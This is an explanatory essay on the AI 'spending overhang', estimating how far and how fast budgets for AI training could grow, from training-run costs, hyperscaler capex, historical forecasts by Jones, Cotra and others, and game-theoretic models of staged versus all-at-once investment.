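# Spending overhang: how far and how fast AI budgets could grow

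## What a spending overhang is and how it is measured

A spending overhang is the gap between what companies and governments spend on artificial intelligence and the most they could spend soon if the payoff looked certain enough. The term comes from the study of how fast AI might progress. Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by training them with more computing power, which costs money. A developer whose budget suddenly grew tenfold might therefore skip some years of ordinary growth. Whether that could happen depends on the size of the gap and how quickly anyone could close it.

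A spending overhang was easiest to believe in a few years ago. In April 2023, the computing for the final training of a leading language model cost an estimated $40 million, while a large technology company was worth around $1 trillion. By that comparison, the industry had hardly begun to spend. Budgets have since grown enormously, though unevenly. Total investment in AI is now large relative to national income, but the cost of training any single model is still a small fraction of national income. Much of the confusion about the overhang comes from mixing up total investment with the cost of training one model.

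A spending overhang can add computing power only after factories make the chips and builders finish the data centers. This distinguishes it from idle hardware, which a new program could use at once, and from undiscovered algorithms, which would get more out of existing chips. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, defines overhang more broadly, as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, above all by using more computing power in training. The post deals mainly with governments that cap training and later lift the cap, and it treats sudden rises in funding as a separate case. But its unit, the order of magnitude, or factor of ten, also works for spending, so room for a hundredfold increase counts as two.

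### What a training run costs

A training run is the continuous computation in which a developer trains one AI model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰. In three months at full speed they would perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but real systems run well below full speed, so 3 × 10²⁶ is more realistic.

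*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis of training compute, gives roughly the same figure for the leading models that developers trained in 2024, such as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. It estimates that GPT-4, from 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 24,000 older chips. It also estimates that the raw speed of the largest training system grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grows only 1.39-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that spending grows about 2.5-fold a year. On these numbers, bigger budgets have enlarged training runs more than better chips have, which is why the limit on budgets matters so much.

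The dollar cost of a run can be measured in two ways. The first is the purchase price of the whole system (chips, networking, buildings and power equipment). Companies record this as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years. The second is the amortised cost, which is the share of the purchase price that the run uses up plus the cost of the energy it consumes.

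Buying a computing system costs about ten times as much as using it for one training run. A 2025 forum discussion of how large a run might be possible in 2027 considered a hypothetical system of 30,000 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips at $5 million each, or $150 billion in total. A training run would occupy the system for three or four months, and that much of its time would cost only about $15 billion. If the system stays useful for about three years, three or four months is roughly a tenth of its life, so the run should account for roughly a tenth of the price. In the remaining months, the owner can use the machines for experiments or for inference, the running of finished models for customers.

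Written out, and leaving energy aside:

amortised cost = purchase price × (length of the run ÷ useful life of the hardware)

The factor of ten is therefore a convention that rests on an assumed lifetime. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of about six years, and data centres seven to 40 years. With a six-year life, a run of three or four months would use up only about a twentieth of the servers' price. A shorter life would raise that share, and is plausible if better chips make old ones uncompetitive after two years.

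| Training system | Possible size of run | Price to buy | Cost of a few months' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100 chips, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $4–5 billion | about $0.5 billion |
| OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, 2026 (400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $25–30 billion | about $3 billion |
| Hypothetical Rubin system, 2027 | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $150 billion | about $15 billion |

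All of these are outside estimates, and the $3 billion for Abilene is just the one-tenth rule applied to the price of the site. The Rubin system was a test of what money might buy, but the estimate's author thought delivering it to one customer by early 2027 was close to impossible.

The right price to use depends on whether the company already owns a suitable data centre. A company that owns one gives up only a few months of its use, so the run costs it the amortised amount. A company that does not own one needs sole use of a very large campus, which nobody may be willing to rent out for a single quarter. It will probably have to raise the full purchase price before it can start, although the money above the amortised cost is not wasted.

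A quoted training cost is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it means the purchase price of the hardware or the amortised cost of using it. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that existing models had cost about $100 million to train and that some then in training were "more like a $1 billion". Nesov (2024), in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, took the second figure as a purchase price and divided it by $40,000, the assumed cost of one H100 with its share of the data centre, to get 25,000 chips. If Amodei instead meant the amortised cost, $1 billion would imply a system worth about $10 billion, with 250,000 chips, ten times as many.

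Most published estimates of training cost also cover only part of what a developer spends. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, an early attempt by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, counts only the computing for each system's final training run. It excludes failed attempts, smaller experiments and salaries.

### Total headroom and single-run headroom

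This section uses two ratios. Both are based on a spending ceiling, which is the largest sum an actor could commit given its income, borrowing power and competing needs.

Total headroom is the spending ceiling for all AI investment divided by current AI investment. If the world invests $1 trillion a year and could invest at most $5 trillion, total headroom is five. Single-run headroom is the most that anyone could spend on one training run divided by the cost of the largest run so far. It can be far larger than total headroom, because a developer can enlarge a run either by adding computing capacity or by giving the run a bigger share of existing capacity.

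The second way is the basis of a rival definition. A forum model of what a pause in AI development would do treated progress as drawing down three pools (investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency) and held the investment pool constant. A commenter replied that this pool is doubling every couple of years. In the commenter's view, the overhang concerns the fraction of the world's AI chips that the largest run uses, not the fraction of world output that the run costs. As factories make more chips, a run of constant size uses a smaller fraction of them, which leaves room for a larger jump even if what anyone can afford stays the same. The commenter concluded that raising spending on training runs quickly now would leave the overhang less time to grow.

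This fraction is the run share, and it connects the two headrooms. Suppose the largest run uses 2 percent of the stock. Handing it the entire stock for the same few months would make it 50 times larger. If investors could also make the stock itself ten times larger, the run could in principle grow 500-fold. In general,

single-run headroom = total headroom ÷ run share

with both costs in amortised terms and on the generous assumption that all the machines could work together on one model. The rival definition thus isolates one factor in the larger sum. It is the factor that could move fastest, since reassigning chips takes less time than making them, and also the one that depends most on who owns them. No developer can requisition its competitors' data centres.

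Either form of headroom measures only money, not how much a much larger training run would achieve. AI Impacts describes two simplified cases. In one, a developer can efficiently turn large sums into training compute, and capability depends only on that compute. In the other, spending on a run much larger than any before it brings almost nothing. According to the post, the truth is somewhere between the two, partly because developers learn from each run how to do the next one.

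### What companies spend now

Most of the money passes through a handful of hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres. Fitzgerald counts Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and his figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024. For 2025, CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025* cites Lisa Shallet, chief investment officer at Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, who puts the hyperscalers' total at nearly $400 billion a year.

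The four companies' guidance for 2026 spending totaled a little over $640 billion in January, including an estimate for Microsoft. The total rose to $720–745 billion by July and narrowed to $720–740 billion after third-quarter results in October. About $725 billion is a reasonable round figure for the year.

Microsoft had money it was ready to spend but could not spend on time. In October, it lowered its expected spending for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed to late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers and said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) in *Fortune*.

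In the third quarter, the four companies spent just over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $840 billion, more than they planned for the year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry agrees to slow down. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, from the Italian outlet LaC News24, reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027 but does not show how it was calculated.

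How large this is relative to the economy depends on what one counts. The consultancy TS Lombard expects the United States to spend about 2 percent of its GDP on AI and data centres in 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). The firm puts the worldwide total at $800 billion and the US share at more than 80 percent. These figures imply a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion, which the calculations below use.

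Epoch AI estimates a lower share from national statistics. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, finds that AI-related investment was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That raised the share for all computing infrastructure to about 1.5 percent, from an average of 0.7 percent in 2015–2022. (The summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 1.4 percent.) To separate AI from ordinary office computing, Epoch AI extends the earlier trend in business spending on computers and attributes all spending above it to AI. It then adds data centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. This method could understate AI investment if firms have cut back on other computers to pay for AI, or overstate it if they have bought more ordinary computers as well.

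Much of the gap between 0.8 percent and 2 percent arises because Epoch's figure covers only investment in the United States during one early quarter. The four hyperscalers spent roughly $130 billion worldwide in that quarter, judging by their later totals, and $210 billion two quarters later, so a share that was accurate in March was out of date by September.

### How much room the totals leave

The four companies plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, about 2.3 percent of US GDP. In the Second World War, military spending took around 40 percent of American output. If AI investment took the same share today, it would come to $12.8 trillion a year, between 17 and 18 times the 2026 figure, or a little over one order of magnitude more. A hundredfold rise would require $72.5 trillion a year, which is more than twice US GDP and therefore impossible even with unlimited financing and electricity.

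The calculation is approximate. It divides worldwide capex by the output of one country, which overstates the share. It also counts some spending that has little to do with AI. The total includes all of Amazon's capex, for example, but the company's cloud division accounted for about 65 percent of that in the third quarter. These errors are partly offset because the total leaves out other builders of data centres and can miss capacity that the four companies rent. Meta, for example, is funding only 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

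Other ways of counting spending give different results, but none makes the hundredfold jump plausible. The broadest, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, includes all US investment in data centres, computers and software, and totals about 3.5 percent of GDP.

| What the count includes | Share of US GDP | Possible multiple at 40% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment in the US, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 50 |
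| All computing infrastructure in the US, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4–1.5% | 27–29 |
| AI and data centres in the US, 2026 forecast | 2% | 20 |
| Four hyperscalers' worldwide capex, 2026 plans | 2.3% | 17–18 |
| Data centres, computers and all software in the US | 3.5% | 11 |

AI investment could grow a hundredfold and stay under 40 percent of GDP only if it started below 0.4 percent, or $128 billion a year. The four hyperscalers now spend more than that in a single quarter. Ordinary growth is also reducing the room left for a sudden increase. The hyperscalers' capex is rising by about 80 percent in 2026, and five more years at that pace would take it past the wartime share of 40 percent, even if nobody suddenly decided to spend more.

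If the largest training run so far had an amortised cost of $1 billion, a round number between the estimates for a 2024 system and for the full Abilene site, spending on a single run could grow about 70-fold. This is because, by the one-tenth rule, three or four months' use of everything the four companies buy in 2026 would cost about $72 billion. Dividing their full $725 billion of capex by $1 billion would give a 725-fold increase, but that compares the cost of using one system with the cost of buying another. Amazon's $220 billion alone would support a run about 20 times larger than today's largest, if all of it went on AI hardware. If the largest run already cost $3 billion, the multiples of 70 and 20 would fall to about 24 and 7. No developer publishes the cost of its largest run. Amodei said in 2024 that he expected runs of $10 billion or even $100 billion by about 2027.

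A training run with an amortised cost of $100 billion, a hundred times that of a $1 billion run, would need about $1 trillion of hardware. That is about 3 percent of US GDP, and close to what Fitzgerald expects the four hyperscalers to spend in total in 2027. Such a run would be difficult to arrange because the hardware would belong to four rival companies, and all of it would have to work on one model for three or four months.

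## The argument that AI budgets could jump suddenly

A spending overhang matters for the pace of progress only if someone closes it quickly. The argument that someone could do so has five premises:

1. AI budgets are far below the most that companies or governments could spend.
2. A decisive enough result would persuade the people who control that money to spend it.
3. They could raise the money quickly.
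4. The money would quickly buy working computing power.
5. A developer could gather enough of that computing power in one training run.

If all five are true, the compute behind the largest AI model could jump within a short time. At the recent growth rate of 3.55-fold a year, the largest training systems would become a hundred times faster in a little over three and a half years even if investors didn't change their minds. For the increase to count as a jump, most of that growth would have to happen in a year or so.

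The argument holds only if every premise is true, so it is less likely to hold than any single premise is to be true. For example, if five independent premises were each 80 percent likely, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent. The premises also limit the size of the jump. If investors could raise 50 times today's budget but chipmakers could deliver only ten times as many chips that year, compute would grow roughly tenfold.

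A laboratory can avoid these limits for a while by giving its largest training run a bigger share of its existing chips. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this could let leading laboratories keep growing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total stock of chips grew more slowly.

### Jones's forecast of 2020

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, made the argument in the summer of 2020, when AI budgets were still tiny. OpenAI had just described GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor. GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic and answer questions without separate training for each task. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones predicted that it would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with timelines "measured in months".

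Jones's case started from budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing, and he guessed that salaries added another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital projects, which he rounded to $100 billion a year for the three. Spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would take 1 percent of that. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market than language models. In Jones's view, executives only had to stop treating language models as speculative research and start estimating how soon they would make a profit. The research firm SemiAnalysis made a similar point in 2023, calling tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run "trivial" for such companies.

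Cheaper computing could stretch the budget further. The $5 million estimate implied a price of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Jones calculated that the best consumer graphics cards could in theory do the same work for $25. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). At $25 per petaflop/s-day, the run would have cost about $91,000. Jones doubted that anyone could reach that price, since GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared much sooner, but he treated it as a lower bound.

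He also went through seven obstacles other than money. Some of them concerned whether a larger model would be worth having:

- **Diminishing returns.** Language models had improved predictably with more compute, but OpenAI's researchers expected the pattern to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones suspected that the limit came from the short passages of text in their experiments, or that he had misunderstood it.
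- **Length of text.** GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and in the standard design the cost rose with the square of that length. Jones saw many possible fixes, though perhaps not within months.
- **Training data.** A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that, so he did not expect a shortage.
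- **Running costs.** A model 1,000 times larger might charge its users $2 a page, which is still cheap beside a human writer.
- **Competition.** If many companies trained similar models, with no patents to protect them, prices would fall until nobody made much profit. Jones thought this would matter little while there was so much human work to replace.

The two physical obstacles were more serious for a forecast measured in months. GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 500 Nvidia chips running for a year. Linking 500,000 of them might require new training methods, and Jones conceded that testing those methods could take longer than the forecast allowed. The second obstacle was the supply of chips. GPT-3's chips were worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project 100 times larger would have needed a full quarter's sales. Three such projects would have taken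 all of Nvidia's data-centre sales for three quarters. Google was better placed because it makes its own chips, but by Jones's own figures, several companies were unlikely to be able to make the jump at once.

He then looked further ahead, which he called "theorycrafting". He estimated that a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would cost about $1 billion, although multiplying GPT-3's $5 million cost by 1,000 gives $5 billion. If such a model were plainly better than people at a wide range of paid work, he expected investors to keep going until the largest models cost a substantial fraction of world output. Spending could then grow by another factor of 1,000, to as much as $1 trillion.

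Jones did not think existing markets could finance a project of that size, because competition would erode the profits first. He saw two ways around this. Transformative AI might create companies worth $100 trillion, or governments might step in, as the United States did with the Apollo programme, which took a share of GDP equivalent to about $1 trillion in 2020. A model that could design better algorithms and chips would take progress further still. If a model 1,000 times larger did not rival people, he expected progress to slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvements.

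### What happened instead

Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had publicly come close to using 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed and called his post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but he now thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

Jones thought he had misjudged how other people would react to GPT-3. It had changed his mind so much that he dropped everything to work on AI safety. He had assumed his reaction was fairly typical, but he later knew of nobody else who had done the same. He still believed developers could run projects on vastly larger budgets, but "just convincing the people with those budgets" had proved much harder than he expected.

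Even the tenfold increase was slow to arrive. According to the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Gopher and Chinchilla, both from Google's laboratory DeepMind, each used less than twice as much training compute as GPT-3. PaLM, which Google announced in 2022, used about eight times as much.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to come near Jones's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 67 times as much as GPT-3. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the best source on costs. It estimates the amortised cost of the hardware over each model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts.

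| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 67-fold |
| Amortised hardware cost, whole development | $4 million | $90 million | about 22-fold |
| Publication | May 2020 | March 2023 | 34 months |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so even counting to that date rather than to publication, the 67-fold increase in compute over GPT-3 took 27 months. Jones believed that the compute behind leading systems was doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would have taken just under two years without any sudden jump. Between the publication of GPT-3 and that of GPT-4, compute doubled only about every five and a half months. Google announced its first model with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in December 2023, more than three years after Jones's essay.

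Jones was more accurate about the budget than about the timing. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to buy, close to the $1 billion that Jones thought a technology company could spare. The amortised cost of the final run was about $40 million, or roughly $165 per petaflop/s-day, which is well below the 2020 figure of $1,000 but still far above $25.

GPT-4's 22-fold increase in training cost was steep but not out of line with the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 12-fold over 34 months. GPT-4's increase was nearly twice that, but estimates for individual models can be wrong by a factor of three or four.

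### Conviction or caution

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction rather than money. GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, he wrote, so the limit was "less hardware than human". He thought Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, was too practical to gamble on very large models. DeepMind, the other, expected to reach general intelligence by inventing brain-like components one at a time, and had enough money from Google to be patient. OpenAI had no such backing and, like a start-up, bet that simple methods would keep improving with scale.

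Branwen thought competitors could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In late October 2020, 152 days after OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody had trained a comparable model. No new model had even passed Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG, which was about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

The delay is good evidence against a quick reaction, but weaker evidence for Branwen's explanation. A shortage of chips and networking skill would have produced the same silence for at least some months, and so would reasonable doubt. One reader of Jones's essay asked whether there was at least a 30 percent chance that Google was right to hold back, because its existing systems might already be good enough for most commercial uses. Jones accepted that figure but said a company would be mad not to stake $1 billion on a 70 percent chance of being first to market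 with a trillion-dollar technology.

He was surely right at those odds, provided that being first was worth so much. The stake was a thousandth of the prize, and a company could lose all of it and barely notice, so it had little reason to wait for better evidence. The strongest point in Branwen's favour is that Google did not move quickly.

By May 2022, when Branwen wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, more organisations had become convinced of the value of scale. Several had built their own versions of GPT-3, and both of Google's laboratories had made scale a priority. Branwen still expected the large companies to keep their best models from the public for fear of bad publicity. In a later note, he called this his most important wrong prediction and described the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the companies into competing openly.

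ChatGPT shows how hard it is to predict which result will move investors, though it cannot explain GPT-4, which had finished training three months before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3 impressed specialists but didn't change most budgets. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page, and according to Branwen, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would become. Later waves of investment were far larger, but anyone predicting a jump still has to guess what kind of news would trigger it.

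### Why investors might build in steps

The sums are now so large that investors have good reason to be cautious. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors could in theory expand computing by several orders of magnitude but would not do so at once, because the costs are enormous and the returns very uncertain. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had already cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, so even a modest overestimate of the returns would be ruinous.

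Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in tenfold steps rather than all at once, using the new capacity and checking what it earns before they commit to the next step. Engineers also have reason to go step by step, since they want to know how well a training method works at one scale before they build for a much larger one. As an example of investors' caution, Epoch AI cites the attempt by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief. Epoch AI doubts the result of an economic model called GATE, which implies that the best course is to invest $25 trillion in AI today.

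An example with invented numbers shows when building in steps makes sense. Suppose a project costs $1 trillion. With probability *p* it works and pays $2.5 trillion, and otherwise it pays nothing. In trillions of dollars, an investor who builds everything at once can expect to gain

2.5*p* − 1

Now suppose that a first stage costing $100 billion would reveal whether the project works. The investor spends the other $900 billion only if the answer is good, and can expect to gain

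−0.1 + *p*(2.5 − 0.9) = −0.1 + 1.6*p*

Building in stages is worth 0.9(1 − *p*) trillion dollars more than building at once. This is the $900 billion that the investor avoids wasting, multiplied by the chance of failure. Building in stages is therefore better unless success is certain. At even odds, it is worth $700 billion, compared with $250 billion for building at once.

Waiting for the answer has a cost, however. Suppose the delay destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, because the profits start later or a competitor takes some of the customers. Building in stages is then worth −0.1 + *p*(1.6 − 2.5*d*), and building at once wins when

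*p*(0.9 + 2.5*d*) > 0.9

| Chance of success | Worth of building at once | Worth of building in stages, if delay costs nothing | Loss from delay above which building at once wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.25 trillion | $0.70 trillion | 36% of the prize |
| 70% | $0.75 trillion | $1.02 trillion | 15% |
| 90% | $1.25 trillion | $1.34 trillion | 4% |
| 99% | $1.475 trillion | $1.484 trillion | 0.4% |

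An investor who discounts future income at 10 percent a year loses 4 percent of the prize's value in only about five months, before counting the benefit of paying for the second stage later. At even odds, the same investor could wait more than four and a half years. Epoch AI expects larger projects to take longer to build, which slows each round of learning and makes it more expensive for an investor who is already confident.

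As the example shows, a result is decisive if it leads investors to expect that waiting would cost them more than a failed project would, after weighting each loss by its probability. An impressive demonstration is not enough if the odds of commercial success remain near 50 percent and competitors can do little harm in the meantime. Even if success paid $25 trillion instead of $2.5 trillion, an investor at even odds would still do better building in stages as long as delay cost nothing. But the larger prize makes delay more expensive, and losing just 3.6 percent of the $25 trillion by waiting would be enough to justify building everything at once.

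The example favours starting with a $100 billion data centre, because it assumes that this would remove all doubt about what a $1 trillion one would earn. In practice, investors might remain nearly as unsure as before. Epoch AI also says that investors may not need to wait for products to reach customers if they can learn earlier from better benchmarks or more reliable forecasts of AI's economic value. But the example also favours spending $1 trillion at once, because it treats losing that much as only ten times as bad as losing $100 billion. A company that would go bankrupt after the larger loss needs much better odds than the table indicates.

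Building in steps can also be fast. If each tenfold step takes two years, growth is about 3.2-fold a year, faster than the roughly 2.5-fold a year at which spending on the largest training systems has been growing. If each step took six months, compute could rise a hundredfold in a year. The path from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks a little like two such steps, since PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4 used about eight times as much as PaLM. However, two different companies trained those models, so the steps were not one investor's plan. The staged-investment argument is stronger against a single enormous commitment than against rapid growth.

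### What rivalry changes

A competitor can make waiting much more expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two identical companies are considering the $1 trillion project. Each can afford it, and there is a 90 percent chance that the technology works for both. If both build everything at once, or both build in stages, they split the $2.5 trillion equally. If only one builds everything at once, it gets the full $2.5 trillion, and the other gives up after its $100 billion first stage.

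| | The other builds at once | The other builds in stages |
|---|---|---|
| A company that builds at once expects | +$125 billion | +$1.25 trillion |
| A company that builds in stages expects | −$100 billion | +$215 billion |

Each company does better by building at once, whatever the other does, so both rush. Together they spend $2 trillion to win $2.5 trillion, although each would earn more if they could agree to build in stages. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the best reason to think that budgets could jump even though investors as a group would do better to be cautious.

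The trap depends on high odds of success and on a prize that mostly goes to the winner. At a 70 percent chance of success, two companies that both built at once would each expect to lose $125 billion, so a company that was sure its rival would build would do better to stay out. And if a latecomer could copy the leader's model cheaply, being first would be worth little, and the rivalry that pushes companies to build sooner could instead leave none of them wanting to build. Jones listed this problem of competition among his obstacles and set it aside, but it matters more at $1 trillion than it did at $1 billion.

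Moving early has recently helped in another way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a market in which demand for AI computing has exceeded supply and even the rental price of four-year-old H100 chips has started to rise sharply. It suggests that Altman's aggressive pursuit of data centre deals may now give OpenAI an important advantage, because the company secured plenty of capacity for the next few years. It cites one estimate that OpenAI has twice as much future capacity under contract as Anthropic.

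A company that expects a shortage of chips and data centres has reason to sign large contracts before it knows what the computing will earn, because there may be nothing left to buy if it waits. But the shortage also makes a sudden leap in compute harder. If several rivals raise their spending at once, part of the extra money goes into higher prices, and some of the compute each company gains would otherwise have gone to the others.

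## Estimates of the most that could be spent on one training run

The size of any jump depends on the most that a developer would pay for one training run. Forecasters have estimated this from national income, the past growth of costs and the returns that better AI might bring. Their figures run from $1 billion to $25 trillion, but much of that spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Some cover only the computing that a run uses up, others cover the price of the whole machine, and the highest covers every kind of investment in AI.

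### A share of national income

The best-known ceiling, 1 percent of GDP, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra tried to predict when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she compared the computing that such a system might need with the computing that someone could afford in each year. She assumed that the budget for the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. From then on, it could grow only as fast as that economy. If the US economy grew by 3 percent a year, the budget would reach the cap around 2042.

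She based the cap on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.5 percent of US GDP at its height, according to the wiki entry *Manhattan Project*. One reader objected that a company with customers worldwide could draw on world output and might manage to spend about four times as much. She replied that she had considered using a share of world output but would have wanted a lower percentage, because people coordinate less well globally than at the scale of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more precedents.

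She also described a more principled method. A forecaster could estimate the total benefit from a transformative model, then the share its developer would keep, and from that work out what a rational company would pay to train it. She guessed that companies would spend less than this because they might be unable to raise the money. The 1 percent is therefore a judgment about how much money one organisation could obtain, and she said she felt quite uncertain about it.

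Cotra's starting point has held up well. In her model, a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion bought 4 × 10²⁶, close to the roughly 3 × 10²⁶ used by the leading models of 2024. Her figure looked high for several years, and in 2022 she became less confident of it. In a forecasting tournament that year, a median forecast for the most expensive training run up to 2024 was $35 million. Before the tournament closed, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which had an amortised cost of about $40 million.

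Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, rates Ajeya Cotra's forecast of companies' willingness to spend as "pretty close". Her large error was in algorithms, where she expected better methods to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year and the actual improvement was about 200 percent. The rating of her spending forecast covers only growth so far, so it does not test her cap. Her assumption that budgets would double only every two years after 2025 already looks slow compared with the 2.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured.

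One percent of US GDP is now about $320 billion. If the largest run costs between $1 billion and $3 billion, developers would have to spend 100 to 300 times more to reach the cap. The four hyperscalers' capital spending, at 2.3 percent of GDP, is already more than twice the cap for a single run.

The cap is also higher than it sounds, because it covers only the computing that the run uses. Under the one-tenth rule, using $320 billion worth of computing in three or four months would take a $3.2 trillion machine. That is 10 percent of US GDP and more than four times the hyperscalers' total planned spending for 2026.

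Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a US government project that takes over private computing power and invests the same fraction of GDP in computing as the Manhattan or Apollo projects took at their peaks. It estimates that by the end of 2027 such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 50 times what OpenAI's Abilene site could do in 2026. The estimate assumes investment and political support and focuses on physical limits, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay for such a project.

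### Extending past growth

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked when the growth of training compute would become unaffordable. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used to train the largest AI models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of that trend from the rental price of Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed.

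On the trend line, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over one million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser calculated that the cost would equal the whole of US GDP, roughly $26 trillion assuming 3 percent growth, by June 2026. That takes just under 16 doublings, or about four and a half years at 3.4 months each. Cheaper chips made little difference because compute was growing more than elevenfold a year, while even a doubling every two years in the compute that a dollar buys is only a 1.4-fold annual improvement. At that rate the date moved to May 2027, and with a doubling every four years it moved to November 2026.

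They did not expect anyone to spend a year's GDP on an AI model. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. The trend had already broken. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date, and GPT-4 used about a twentieth of the compute implied for August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it. June 2026 has now passed, and even a $3 billion run costs only about a ten-thousandth of US GDP.

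The growth that replaced the old trend was slower but still steep, and forecasters at first underestimated it. In January 2023, Epoch AI estimated when the cost of the largest run would pass Cotra's 1 percent, then worth $233 billion. Extrapolating the growth in costs across 124 systems, about 3.1-fold a year, gave 2032. The Epoch AI researcher's own forecast was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. It started from $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of only 1.6-fold a year.

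That slower rate came from the 25 largest systems, and a few early outliers distorted it. DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute for their time that later systems looked modest by comparison. Using better price data, Cottier and colleagues later found annual growth of 2.4-fold, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, $380 million in 2025 would become $233 billion in 2032, the date set aside as naive in the earlier forecast.

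Their way of calculating amortised cost also helps to explain the one-tenth rule. Instead of assuming a fixed lifetime for the hardware, they estimate how fast it loses value as better chips arrive:

amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware when the run starts × length of the run in years × 0.32

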